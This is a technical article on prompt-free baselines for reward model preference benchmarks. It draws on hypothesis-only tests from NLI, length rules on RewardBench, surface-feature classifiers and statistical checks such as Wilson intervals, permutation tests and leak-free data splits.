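# Testing Preference Pairs Without the Prompt: Response-Only and Surface-Feature Baselines for Reward Model Benchmarks

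## Why a preference test should be hard without the prompt

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and its scores are meant to predict which response people would prefer. Developers usually make one by copying a language model, replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number, and training the result on records of which of two answers people preferred. They then use the scores to train a chatbot, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because this training pushes the chatbot toward whatever scores well, a flaw in the reward model can become a flaw in the chatbot, so researchers want to test the reward model by itself first.

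The usual test of a reward model is a set of preference pairs. Each pair is one prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 such pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of wins, and guessing gives 50%.

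One of their prompts supplies a paragraph about the Amazon and asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in it, one word to a line, sorted by count. The chosen response gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected response gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" occurs seven times, so both are wrong, but the chosen one is closer. Someone who saw only the responses could not check the counts. The responses differ in one digit, some capital letters, and the order of their lines. The chosen lines run from high to low, which matters only because the prompt asks for sorting. A guesser might still favour the tidier list and would be right here, though tidiness alone is a poor reason to prefer it.

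A prompt-free baseline is any classifier that must pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt. Its accuracy shows how much of a benchmark a classifier can pass without an input the task seems to require.

### What the training loss rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$:

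$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training lowers the average of $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where the reward gap $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. At a gap of 0, the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is 50% and the loss is 0.693. At a gap of 2, they are 88% and 0.127.

Only the gap between the two responses' scores matters, which limits what the prompt can contribute. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that adding the same quantity to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within that prompt unchanged. A reward model therefore gains nothing from detecting that a question is hard or tends to draw poor answers. The prompt helps only to the extent that it changes how the two responses compare.

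Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that training does not necessarily force a reward model to use the prompt. The space of possible responses is far larger than any dataset, so each response pair typically appears under only one prompt. The model can then reduce the loss by widening the score gap between preferred and rejected responses, even if its scores depend on the response alone.

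Showing the same two responses under two prompts, with opposite labels, would prevent this. A prompt-free score would have a gap of $\Delta$ in one case and $-\Delta$ in the other, so the summed loss would be smallest at $\Delta=0$, where each case has a loss of 0.693. Only using the prompt could reduce the loss further. If response pairs seldom recur, such reversals are too rare to prevent this in most cases.

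Memorising individual responses would lower the training loss but would not help on new pairs, so the shortcut can work on a benchmark only if some regularity holds across pairs. Mao and colleagues deliberately created one with a training set in which the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. On that set, a score that only gave the longer response a fixed lead of 1.39 would cut the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500 (a calculation from the 80% figure, not a result from their experiments). The small reward model they trained on this data quickly picked up the length preference and averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, against 55.8% when they steered training toward pairs with small prompt-free gaps. This finding concerns skewed training data, and separate tests are needed to determine whether finished reward models ignore their prompts.

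### Hypotheses without premises

The idea of withholding part of the input comes largely from research on natural language inference. In that task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 such pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. MultiNLI later applied much the same method to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

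Whether a hypothesis is true given a caption depends on both sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not help predict the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

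The clues were ordinary features of wording and length. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailed sentence, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", drops the details and makes the count less exact. The worker's neutral sentence adds a motive, "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction adds a "not". Across the corpus, purpose clauses, words like "because", and embellishments such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" pointed to neutral. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction, as did "sleeping", which contradicts nearly anything a person in a photograph might be doing. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer than entailed ones. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (roughly, words), whereas 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.

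Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts and traced them to shortcuts workers take to write quickly. Some may have come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines illustrated the neutral label with puppies running "to catch a stick", which is a purpose clause. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for negation, which is that the easiest way to contradict a description of a boy in a pool is to write that nobody is in a pool. The study found that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled contradiction.

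An artifact in this sense is a pattern, left by the way a dataset was made, that lets a model predict the label without the ability the test is meant to measure. Artifacts inflate scores through the distribution of examples, even when each example is correct. The woman who is not taking money does contradict the caption. When Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether fastText had classified each item correctly, one of the best full models of the day scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Stronger models narrowed the gap without closing it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, built their own hard set from items whose telltale phrases point to the wrong label. The language model RoBERTa scored 98.9% on their easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones.

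Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural classifier in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They grouped the datasets by origin. For elicited datasets, people wrote the hypotheses on request. For judged datasets, people labelled sentence pairs that mostly came from automatic methods. For recast datasets, a program converted data from another task.

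| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | elicited | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |
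| MPE | judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The classifier beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its relative gains were largest on datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. It scored twice the baseline on SNLI and more than 50% above it on MultiNLI, compared with about a third above it on SPR. On each of the other four datasets, it predicted the same label for every example.

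Two of the smaller cases don't depend on giveaway words such as "nobody". FN+ replaces words with supposed paraphrases, and a bad replacement often produces broken English as well as a false inference. Poliak and colleagues sampled 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed, and found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second. In SPR, the classifier correctly labelled "experts" as sentient and "the campaign" as not sentient, which can be judged from general knowledge without the context. Poliak and colleagues hesitated to call this a fault, but they wanted dataset builders to know when the context is unnecessary.

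The test has since become fairly routine, but its results still need careful interpretation. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and takes this as evidence of robustness against simple artifacts. That inference is safe only if the models had labelled examples from which to learn the dataset's artifacts. Without them, a model given only the hypothesis can answer "neutral" every time. If the three labels are equally common, this gives an F1 score of about 17%, averaged over the labels, however many artifacts the data contains.

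### Two endings and no story

Inference items have one hypothesis and three possible labels. The Story Cloze task is much closer in form to a preference pair. Each item has a four-sentence story and two candidate endings, one right and one wrong. The story corresponds to the prompt, the right ending to the chosen response, and the wrong ending to the rejected response.

Its makers had the same worker write both endings for a story, so that differences between authors' styles could not distinguish them. They required each ending to be realistic and sensible when read out of context. Other workers then rated the completed stories, and the makers discarded any whose two endings did not clearly differ in coherence. Nine baseline methods scored near chance.

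Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, identified the right ending to a story well above chance using only the endings. They trained a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, on an ending's length, four-character sequences, and short word sequences with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their parts of speech. It classified 64.5% of endings correctly when judging them one at a time. When choosing between a story's two endings, exactly one of which is right, it was correct 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best result then published. A neural language model that did use the story reached 67.7%. Combining the two gave 75.2%, a new record on this test of story understanding, but only 2.8 points above the classifier that used no story.

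Right endings more often used "and", adjectives and infinitives, while wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun. In one story, John admits to a woman at work that he has been acting silly to win her over. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance", and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected." No single cue is strong (average length differed by only about a quarter of a word), but the cues are stronger in combination.

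The classifier's accuracy rose from 64.5% on single endings to 72.4% on pairs. If its scores for right and wrong endings followed two bell curves of equal width, and the two endings of a story were otherwise unrelated, 64.5% on single endings would imply about 70% on pairs. This rough estimate, which Schwartz and colleagues do not report, suggests that most of the gain comes from having two chances to see the cue. Preference benchmarks also use pairs, so they amplify weak regularities in the same way.

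Schwartz and colleagues attribute the difference to the writing task, because inventing an incoherent ending is odd and people write differently while doing it. They also ran their classifier on COPA, a commonsense test whose writers had been told to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and it scored 53.2%, close to chance. This suggests that careful instructions help but doesn't prove it, since COPA is also much smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

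### When language models write the text

Labels can be easier to predict from the hypothesis alone when a language model writes the data than when hurried crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, regenerated part of the corpus, and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the result. The classifiers, based on the small language model BERT, reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same method on the human-written SNLI.

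The first version of *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reported that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 86% accuracy on data written by Mistral 7B, 91% on Llama-2 70B's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels were also the most accurate of the three. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of those they checked, against 92.7% for human-written SNLI, so a dataset can evidently have accurate labels and still contain heavy artifacts. GPT-4's hypotheses are repetitive enough to reveal their labels. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training portion of its dataset, and if the three labels are equally common, "swimming" appears in roughly a third of the contradictions (calculated from the published word counts). A simple classifier using ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy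 on each model-written dataset but barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI.

Some of the cues that give away the label appear in both human and model writing. A BERT classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on new human-written ones. Several of the telltale words also appear in the prompt's examples, which suggests that the models copied them. All three models date from 2023 and the study used their unfiltered output, so the percentages may not hold for current models or curated data. Still, most responses in reward model benchmarks come from language models, many of them from that period.

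### From hypotheses to responses

The same problem can easily arise in preference pairs. A person or model produces the better and worse texts under different conditions, which leave detectable differences between them. Preference pairs are more exposed than Story Cloze in one respect. In Story Cloze, one author wrote both endings, whereas RewardBench's easiest chat subset takes every chosen response from GPT-4 Turbo and every rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. A classifier could pick the chosen responses in that subset just by learning to recognise which model wrote them.

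The standard for judging hypothesis-only baselines on inference datasets does not transfer to preference benchmarks. Poliak and colleagues cite a definition on which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. Under a definition like that, what the hypothesis reveals by itself is irrelevant, so a hypothesis-only score well above the majority class indicates a flaw in the dataset. Preference has no such definition, and a response can be visibly bad even without the prompt. When Lambert and colleagues checked candidate pairs for RewardBench by hand, they found that very low ratings often went to gibberish or repetitive text, and gibberish loses under almost any prompt. Among the inference datasets, FN+ is the closest parallel because it contains broken sentences. Accuracy above 50% without the prompt is therefore expected on many valid preference pairs,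 and whether visible quality counts as an artifact depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

For other pairs, the better response depends entirely on the prompt. RewardBench contains refusals that are the chosen response because the request was dangerous, and refusals that are the rejected response because a harmless request only sounded dangerous. It also borrows pairs from LLMBar, a test set that *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced. For one group of these, the builders took an instruction, found a similar one, and had a stronger model answer the similar instruction while a weaker model answered the original. The rejected response therefore tends to look better than the chosen one. A judge that prefers polished responses should score below 50% on such pairs, and several of the language models that the builders tested as judges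 did worse than chance on LLMBar's adversarial part. But a classifier trained on enough of these pairs could learn that the more polished response is usually the rejected one, and it would then score well without reading the instructions.

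## Choosing what the classifier sees, and training and scoring it

Prompt-free baselines range from a word count to a language model given both full responses. A classifier given more text can find more regularities, but it becomes harder to tell which ones it used. It therefore makes sense to run several baselines, starting with the least input, and note where accuracy rises.

### From a word count to a language model judge

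The simplest input for a classifier is the difference in length between the two responses. A rule such as "pick the longer one" needs no training and is easy to interpret, but it only detects a consistent preference for longer or shorter responses. It finds little if people prefer medium-length answers. It also scores exactly 50% if the longer response wins 70% of the pairs in one subset and 30% in another of the same size. RewardBench's safety pairs are prone to this cancellation because refusals are usually short, and they are the chosen response in some subsets and the rejected one in others.

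A vector of surface features adds layout and sentence shape, but it doesn't record which words the responses use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used five measurements: number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, punctuation density, and the share of distinct words. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists) in its public ranking of chatbots, and the ranking changed.

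Surface features also overlap, so a classifier's coefficient for any one of them can be misleading. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gave each training pair a weight meant to make a retrained reward model less dependent on style, then correlated these weights with chosen-minus-rejected differences in surface features. For numbered lists, the correlation was −0.075 over all 74,508 pairs but −0.006 among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed in length by fewer than 30 words, so the apparent effect of lists was mostly an effect of length.

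Function-word rates are the frequencies of words such as "the", "of" and "but", which carry grammar more than subject matter. Ma and colleagues used a fixed list of 150 such words. These rates can reflect a writer's habits without conveying the topic or the facts, though the separation isn't perfect. If the list includes "I" and "not", a classifier can use them to spot refusals, even though refusing is a matter of content.

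A bag of words counts each word, and often each two-word sequence, but otherwise ignores word order. It can pick up refusal phrases, stock openings and favourite adjectives, but it cannot detect whether an argument is valid or a sum is correct. Subtracting one response's counts from the other's mostly cancels topic words, since both responses address the same request.

A fine-tuned encoder is a small language model, such as BERT, trained further to output a label. It processes the response text in order and can also detect broken grammar, contradictions and some factual errors. However, it needs more examples, and it is hard to tell which cue it used.

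Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested several of these inputs on a related task, identifying which of five chat models wrote a response. The task is relevant because the two responses in a preference pair often come from different models. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1 |
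| Words in order, without punctuation or markdown | 95.1 |
| The same words, shuffled | 88.9 |
| Weighted counts of words and two-word sequences | 85.5 |
| Markdown elements, with all other text masked | 73.1 |
| Shuffled letters | 39.1 |

The word counts went into a logistic regression, and the other inputs went into a fine-tuned language model. The classifiers can evidently identify most authors from word choice alone, and many from the markdown skeleton. Even when the letters were shuffled, the language model did better than guessing, perhaps partly because shuffling doesn't change a response's length.

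These classifiers had 10,000 training responses from each model, and accuracy levelled off at about that number. A reward model benchmark has far fewer. If an encoder trained on 200 pairs scores 50%, the pairs may still contain a pattern that it had too little data to learn. A bag of words or a short feature vector is often the better choice for a small benchmark.

The richest option is a language model judge that is given the two responses without the prompt and picks the better one. It needs no training pairs and has broad general knowledge. It can often infer the missing question. From "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, it can work out what was asked and recognize that the answer is wrong. But without labelled examples, it cannot learn a quirk of one benchmark, such as a tendency for chosen responses to end with an offer of further help.

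Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position or label. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a correction for a similar task, in which a language model decides which of two system prompts produced a response. The model scores the response with the prompts in both orders, and averaging the results cancels any bias toward "A" or "B". A prompt-free judge likewise needs to score each pair of responses in both orders and average the results.

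### Which pairs the classifier learned from

A classifier trained on one part of a benchmark and tested on another shows whether something in the responses predicts the label, but the pattern it finds may exist only in that benchmark. To test whether cues from elsewhere carry over, the classifier can be trained on other preference data and then frozen. This is closer to how a reward model is tested, since it also relies on cues it learned from its own training data. Length rules fixed in advance and untrained judges belong with the frozen classifiers because they use none of the benchmark's labels.

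The two kinds of result can disagree. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, a frozen classifier that scores polished responses higher should do worse than chance, while one trained on those pairs could learn to score polished responses lower and do well. Reporting only the frozen result would make the pairs look resistant to shortcuts, and reporting only the other would suggest that ordinary reward models are helped by a cue that actually lowers their accuracy.

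A useful intermediate test is to train the classifier on all but one subset of a benchmark and test it on the remaining one. Cues to authorship, at least, seem to generalize well across sets of prompts. When Sun and colleagues trained on responses to one of four prompt collections and tested on another, using four smaller models, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%.

None of these tests shows that a particular reward model uses the cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) distinguish patterns in the data from patterns a model uses. They first looked for surface patterns associated with a label in MultiNLI. They then had a language model edit each pattern out of examples while preserving the meaning, and checked whether a trained classifier's predictions changed. This confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same dataset.

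### Fitting the classifier

Let $f(y)$ be the list of features of a response $y$, and let $w$ be a list of weights, one per feature. The classifier gives each response the score $w\cdot f(y)$, and its probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(f(A)-f(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score that ignores the prompt, so the classifier is a very small prompt-free reward model. Fitting it takes a logistic regression on the feature differences with no intercept. An intercept is a constant that the regression would add to every example, and here it would be a preference for whichever response came first. Without it, swapping $A$ and $B$ turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, so the classifier favors the same response in either order.

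If the chosen response always comes first, every example has the same label, and a model with an intercept can get them all right by predicting "first" every time. Putting the responses in random order prevents this. The order doesn't affect the fit of the no-intercept regression, though standard software usually needs examples of both labels to run. Analysts often standardise features. Dividing the feature differences by their standard deviation is harmless, but subtracting their mean brings an intercept back in.

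An encoder that reads both responses together has no such built-in symmetry. Randomizing their order during training reduces position bias but doesn't guarantee its absence. One can correct for this by scoring each test pair in both orders and using half the difference, $\tfrac12[s(A,B)-s(B,A)]$, where $s(A,B)$ is the encoder's score in favour of the response shown first.

The classifier must be tested on pairs it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the benchmark into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Pairs with the same prompt or near-duplicate prompts must stay in the same part. For example, RM-Bench presents each response in three styles and pairs every chosen version with every rejected version, so one original pair becomes nine. If those nine pairs are split across parts, the same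 texts appear in both training and testing.

Every choice that depends on the labels, including how strongly to penalise large weights and which features to keep, also has to be made inside the training folds. Splitting those folds further provides data for making these choices. Suppose an analyst tries 20 settings on 150 pairs with no pattern to learn and reports the best test score. If the settings behave independently, that score will average about 58% (by the normal approximation). Real settings resemble one another, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it would still look like a real effect.

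Results should appear for each subset as well as overall. A pooled figure can hide cues that reverse between subsets, as in the length example, or mostly reflect one large, badly built subset.

### How a preference probe scored 21.75%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study, whose errors are easy to repeat with a prompt-free baseline. The study's small classifiers, called probes, read the internal activations of a frozen language model. These activations reflect the conversation as well as the reply, so the probes are not prompt-free themselves. The data are from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between two assistant replies. One probe is a no-intercept logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' activations. Another looks at one reply at a time and labels it as chosen or rejected.

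In version 1, the probe for single replies was right only 21.75% of the time, while the difference probe reached 84.5%. A score far below 50% on balanced labels requires information about the labels, just as a high score does, and here that information came from the split. Kirin instead took the contrast between the two probes as evidence that the language model stores preference as a comparison between replies.

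Version 1 split the data by row, so 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies in a pair share a conversation but have opposite labels. The probe fitted features specific to each conversation, so it tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which was wrong.

The same mistake inflated the difference probe's score. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference between the activations and its negative. When one row was in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that had fitted the first automatically got the second right. Once Kirin split the data by pair and made sure that the differing text stayed in the input, the difference probe scored 61.5% and the probe for single replies labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. Counting the pairs with a row on each side of the split would have exposed the fault, because the count should be zero.

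Version 1 also included a larger evaluator that read both replies and reached 95.2% accuracy, but the test always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran it, reversing the order lowered its accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. Scored in both orders, it reached 64.7%. The evaluator favored the first reply even though it had been trained with the replies in random order.

Version 2 fixed the split but still had a problem with long inputs. The software cut each conversation after 384 tokens, which could remove the final reply, the only part that differs within a pair. This made the two texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were identical to begin with, and the scoring counted every tie as an error. Giving all 649 pairs half credit raised the difference probe's score from 56.5% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in training data, where truncation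 had made both sides identical in 2,504 of 77,012 pairs. A response-only baseline has no prompt to use up the limit, but two long solutions with the same opening can still become identical. Ties should count as one half, and the results should include the number of ties.

Kirin's corrected experiments also compared scoring each response separately with reading the two together. A small neural network that scored them separately picked the preferred response in 64.9% of pairs, and one that read them together did so in 65.6%. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.0 to 1.4 points, so scoring responses separately lost little accuracy on this dataset.

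### Keeping length out of a text classifier

When an encoder succeeds, length is one of the first explanations to rule out. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ruled it out for a classifier that is given only the text of a response and predicts whether a person or a language model wrote it. The study is relevant here for its method, since it doesn't measure preference. Length would have been a strong clue, because the human answers in two of their test sets averaged 104 and 126 words, against 202 and 287 for the models' answers.

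They fine-tuned DeBERTa, another small language model, on 2,073 pairs of human and model answers, withholding the prompts, the models' names and the subject areas. They divided the prompts into five folds, and for each classifier they used three folds for training, one to decide when to stop training, and one for testing. They cut the responses to the same number of words, up to 192, before comparing them, and discarded cases shorter than eight words. Even so, the classifier distinguished human answers from those of the original models almost perfectly.

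They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly picked response from one group scores higher than a randomly picked response from the other. They computed it within each fold and then averaged the results. Computing it within folds matters because the five separately trained classifiers may score on different scales, so a score of 2 from one may be weaker evidence than a score of 1 from another. Comparing the two responses in a single pair avoids this problem because the same classifier scores both.

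Cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one can still reveal which was longer. The shorter response keeps its natural ending, while the longer one may stop mid-sentence, and an encoder could use that difference. Cutting both well before the end of the shorter response would remove this clue but discard more of their content.

Yuan and colleagues also report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC. That suits their question of how far apart two groups are, but it would be a mistake for a preference baseline, where the direction is part of the result. Guessing on 150 pairs and reporting the larger of the accuracy and its complement gives about 53% on average. The system-prompt study reports scores well below chance for some judges without reversing them, because deciding to reverse them would have required labelled examples. A score of 40% from an untrained prompt-free judge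 should likewise be reported as 40%.

### From single responses to pairs

Some studies report how often a classifier labels a single response correctly, which isn't comparable with pairwise accuracy. Suppose the scores of chosen and rejected responses follow two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means a distance $d$ apart. The best cut-off for labelling single responses lies halfway between the means. Chosen and rejected responses each fall on the correct side of it with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

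In a pair, the classifier is right when the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's is positive. If the two scores are independent, this difference has mean $d$ and variance 2, so

$$\text{accuracy on single responses}=\Phi\!\left(\frac d2\right),\qquad \text{pairwise accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac d{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Since $d/\sqrt2$ is larger than $d/2$, accuracy on single responses understates pairwise accuracy. Under these assumptions, 60% on single responses becomes 64% on pairs, 65% becomes 71%, and 70% becomes 77%. The best style-only classifier that Ma and colleagues trained reached 65%. If it judged responses one at a time, as their description suggests, the comparable pairwise figure, which they do not report, would be about 71% by this calculation.

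Kirin's probe did better on pairs than the formula predicts. It labelled 54.9% of replies correctly, which converts to a pairwise accuracy of about 57%, but it ranked 60.8% of the same pairs correctly. The most likely reason is that the formula assumes the two scores are independent. Two replies to one conversation have much in common, and anything that raises both scores equally makes single replies harder to label but cancels out when the two are compared. If the scores have correlation $\rho$, pairwise accuracy becomes $\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\big)$, and a correlation of about 0.6 would account for Kirin's figures. Responses to one prompt usually share a topic and a rough length, so the simple conversion probably underestimates pairwise accuracy on preference benchmarks too. The Story Cloze classifier also did slightly better on pairs than the conversion predicts, which is consistent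 with this explanation.

### Intervals, shuffled labels and several features at once

Many subsets are small, so a score needs an interval. Ma and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their reward models' accuracies, a standard choice for proportions that behaves well in small samples. For $n$ pairs, an observed accuracy $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

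| Pairs | Correct | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 17 | 60.7 | 42.4 to 76.4 |
| 150 | 90 | 60.0 | 52.0 to 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60.0 | 56.9 to 63.0 |

One of the chat subsets in *RewardBench* has only 28 prompts, so a classifier would need 20 correct answers there for the confidence interval around its accuracy to be entirely above 50%. With 150 pairs, an accuracy of 60% is distinguishable from guessing, but 55.3% (83 correct answers) is not, because its interval runs from 47.3% to 63.1%. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 55% is enough to rule out guessing.

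The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. When several pairs share a prompt, a bootstrap over prompts is safer. It repeatedly samples prompts with replacement, keeps all the pairs of each sampled prompt together, and recomputes the accuracy. The spread of these accuracies gives the interval.

A label-permutation test estimates how accurate the whole procedure would be if the labels carried no information. The analyst tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap "chosen" and "rejected", then repeats the training, including all tuning, and records the cross-validated accuracy. After 999 such runs, the p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000, where b is the number of runs that matched or beat the accuracy with the real labels.

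The shuffled scores should centre near 50%. If they don't, the split may be faulty. With Kirin's original split by row, assigning random labels to whole pairs would still have given the difference probe a high score and the single-reply probe a low one. The leak depended only on partners having opposite labels, which shuffling by pair preserves.

Testing features one by one can also produce false positives. With 20 independent features unrelated to the label, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 64%. Ravuru and Srivastava screened their surface patterns with Fisher's exact test, which checks whether a pattern and a label occur together more often than expected by chance. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts every pattern up to that rank.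 This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted patterns to 5%. They also required each surviving pattern to pass again on examples held out from the first round.

Preference pairs allow a simpler test of each feature that also accounts for the pairing. Suppose that in 60 pairs exactly one response contains a heading, and that this response is the chosen one in 40 of them. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. That looks convincing if the feature was named in advance. But if it is the only promising result among 20 features, the procedure requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, and the heading doesn't pass.

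### One chosen response against three

*RewardBench 2* (2025) usually offers one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing gives 25% rather than 50%. A prompt-free classifier can be tested the same way by having it score all four responses. Under the independent normal model above, a classifier with a pairwise accuracy of 60% would rank the correct response first about 35% of the time. A score of 35% on such a benchmark can therefore reflect a cue as strong as one that gives 60% on ordinary pairs.

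Splitting each item into three pairs restores chance accuracy to 50%, but the pairs are not independent because they share the same chosen response. A thousand prompts yield 3,000 pairs, which give less precise estimates than 3,000 independent pairs would, so the bootstrap should resample prompts rather than pairs. For the permutation test, the analyst randomly labels one of each item's four responses as correct. The benchmark's Ties subset, in which several answers are correct, is scored differently and needs its own baseline. The official total is an unweighted average over six domains, so a strong cue in a small domain can shift it as much as one in a large domain.

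## Testing length alone

The simplest prompt-free baseline ranks two responses by their length. RewardBench is a good place to test it because Lambert and colleagues tried to keep length from helping. They knew reward models tend to favour long answers, so they aimed for chosen responses that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. For one chat subset, they paired a strong model whose answers averaged 1,790 characters with a weaker one whose answers averaged 1,774. They compared average lengths in every subset, but conceded that more detailed statistical tests were needed.

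*Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) includes a more direct check. The paper is mainly about FLAMe, a family of language models that Google trained to judge text, but an appendix gives the share of RewardBench pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

| Category | Pairs | Longer response chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 79.1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 29.6 |
| Safety | 740 | 41.9 |
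| Math | 447 | 6.5 |
| Coding | 984 | 35.7 |

The builders clearly missed their aim in Chat. In Math, picking the shorter response is right about 93% of the time.

### Two length rules

These percentages are enough to score two simple rules, although Vu and colleagues did not do so themselves. One rule always picks the longer response. The other picks the longer response in Chat and the shorter one everywhere else. RewardBench weights math and coding equally within its Reasoning section, so the longer response wins (6.5 + 35.7) / 2 = 21.1% of the time there. The four sections then count equally, as *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) also describes. (The original overall score included some older test sets at half weight, which the length figures don't cover.) In the order Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, the two averages are

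$$\frac{79.1+29.6+41.9+21.1}{4}=42.9\%,\qquad \frac{79.1+70.4+58.1+78.9}{4}=71.6\%$$

The first result shows only a mild lean toward short answers because it pools sections with opposite leans, which partly cancel. Chat leans strongly toward long answers. A length rule that can change direction between sections beats some of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested. Over the same four sections, OLMo-7B-Instruct averages 68.6% and Zephyr-7B-Gemma 68.2%, while the best model in their paper, ArmoRM, averages 90.8% (all calculated from their section scores).

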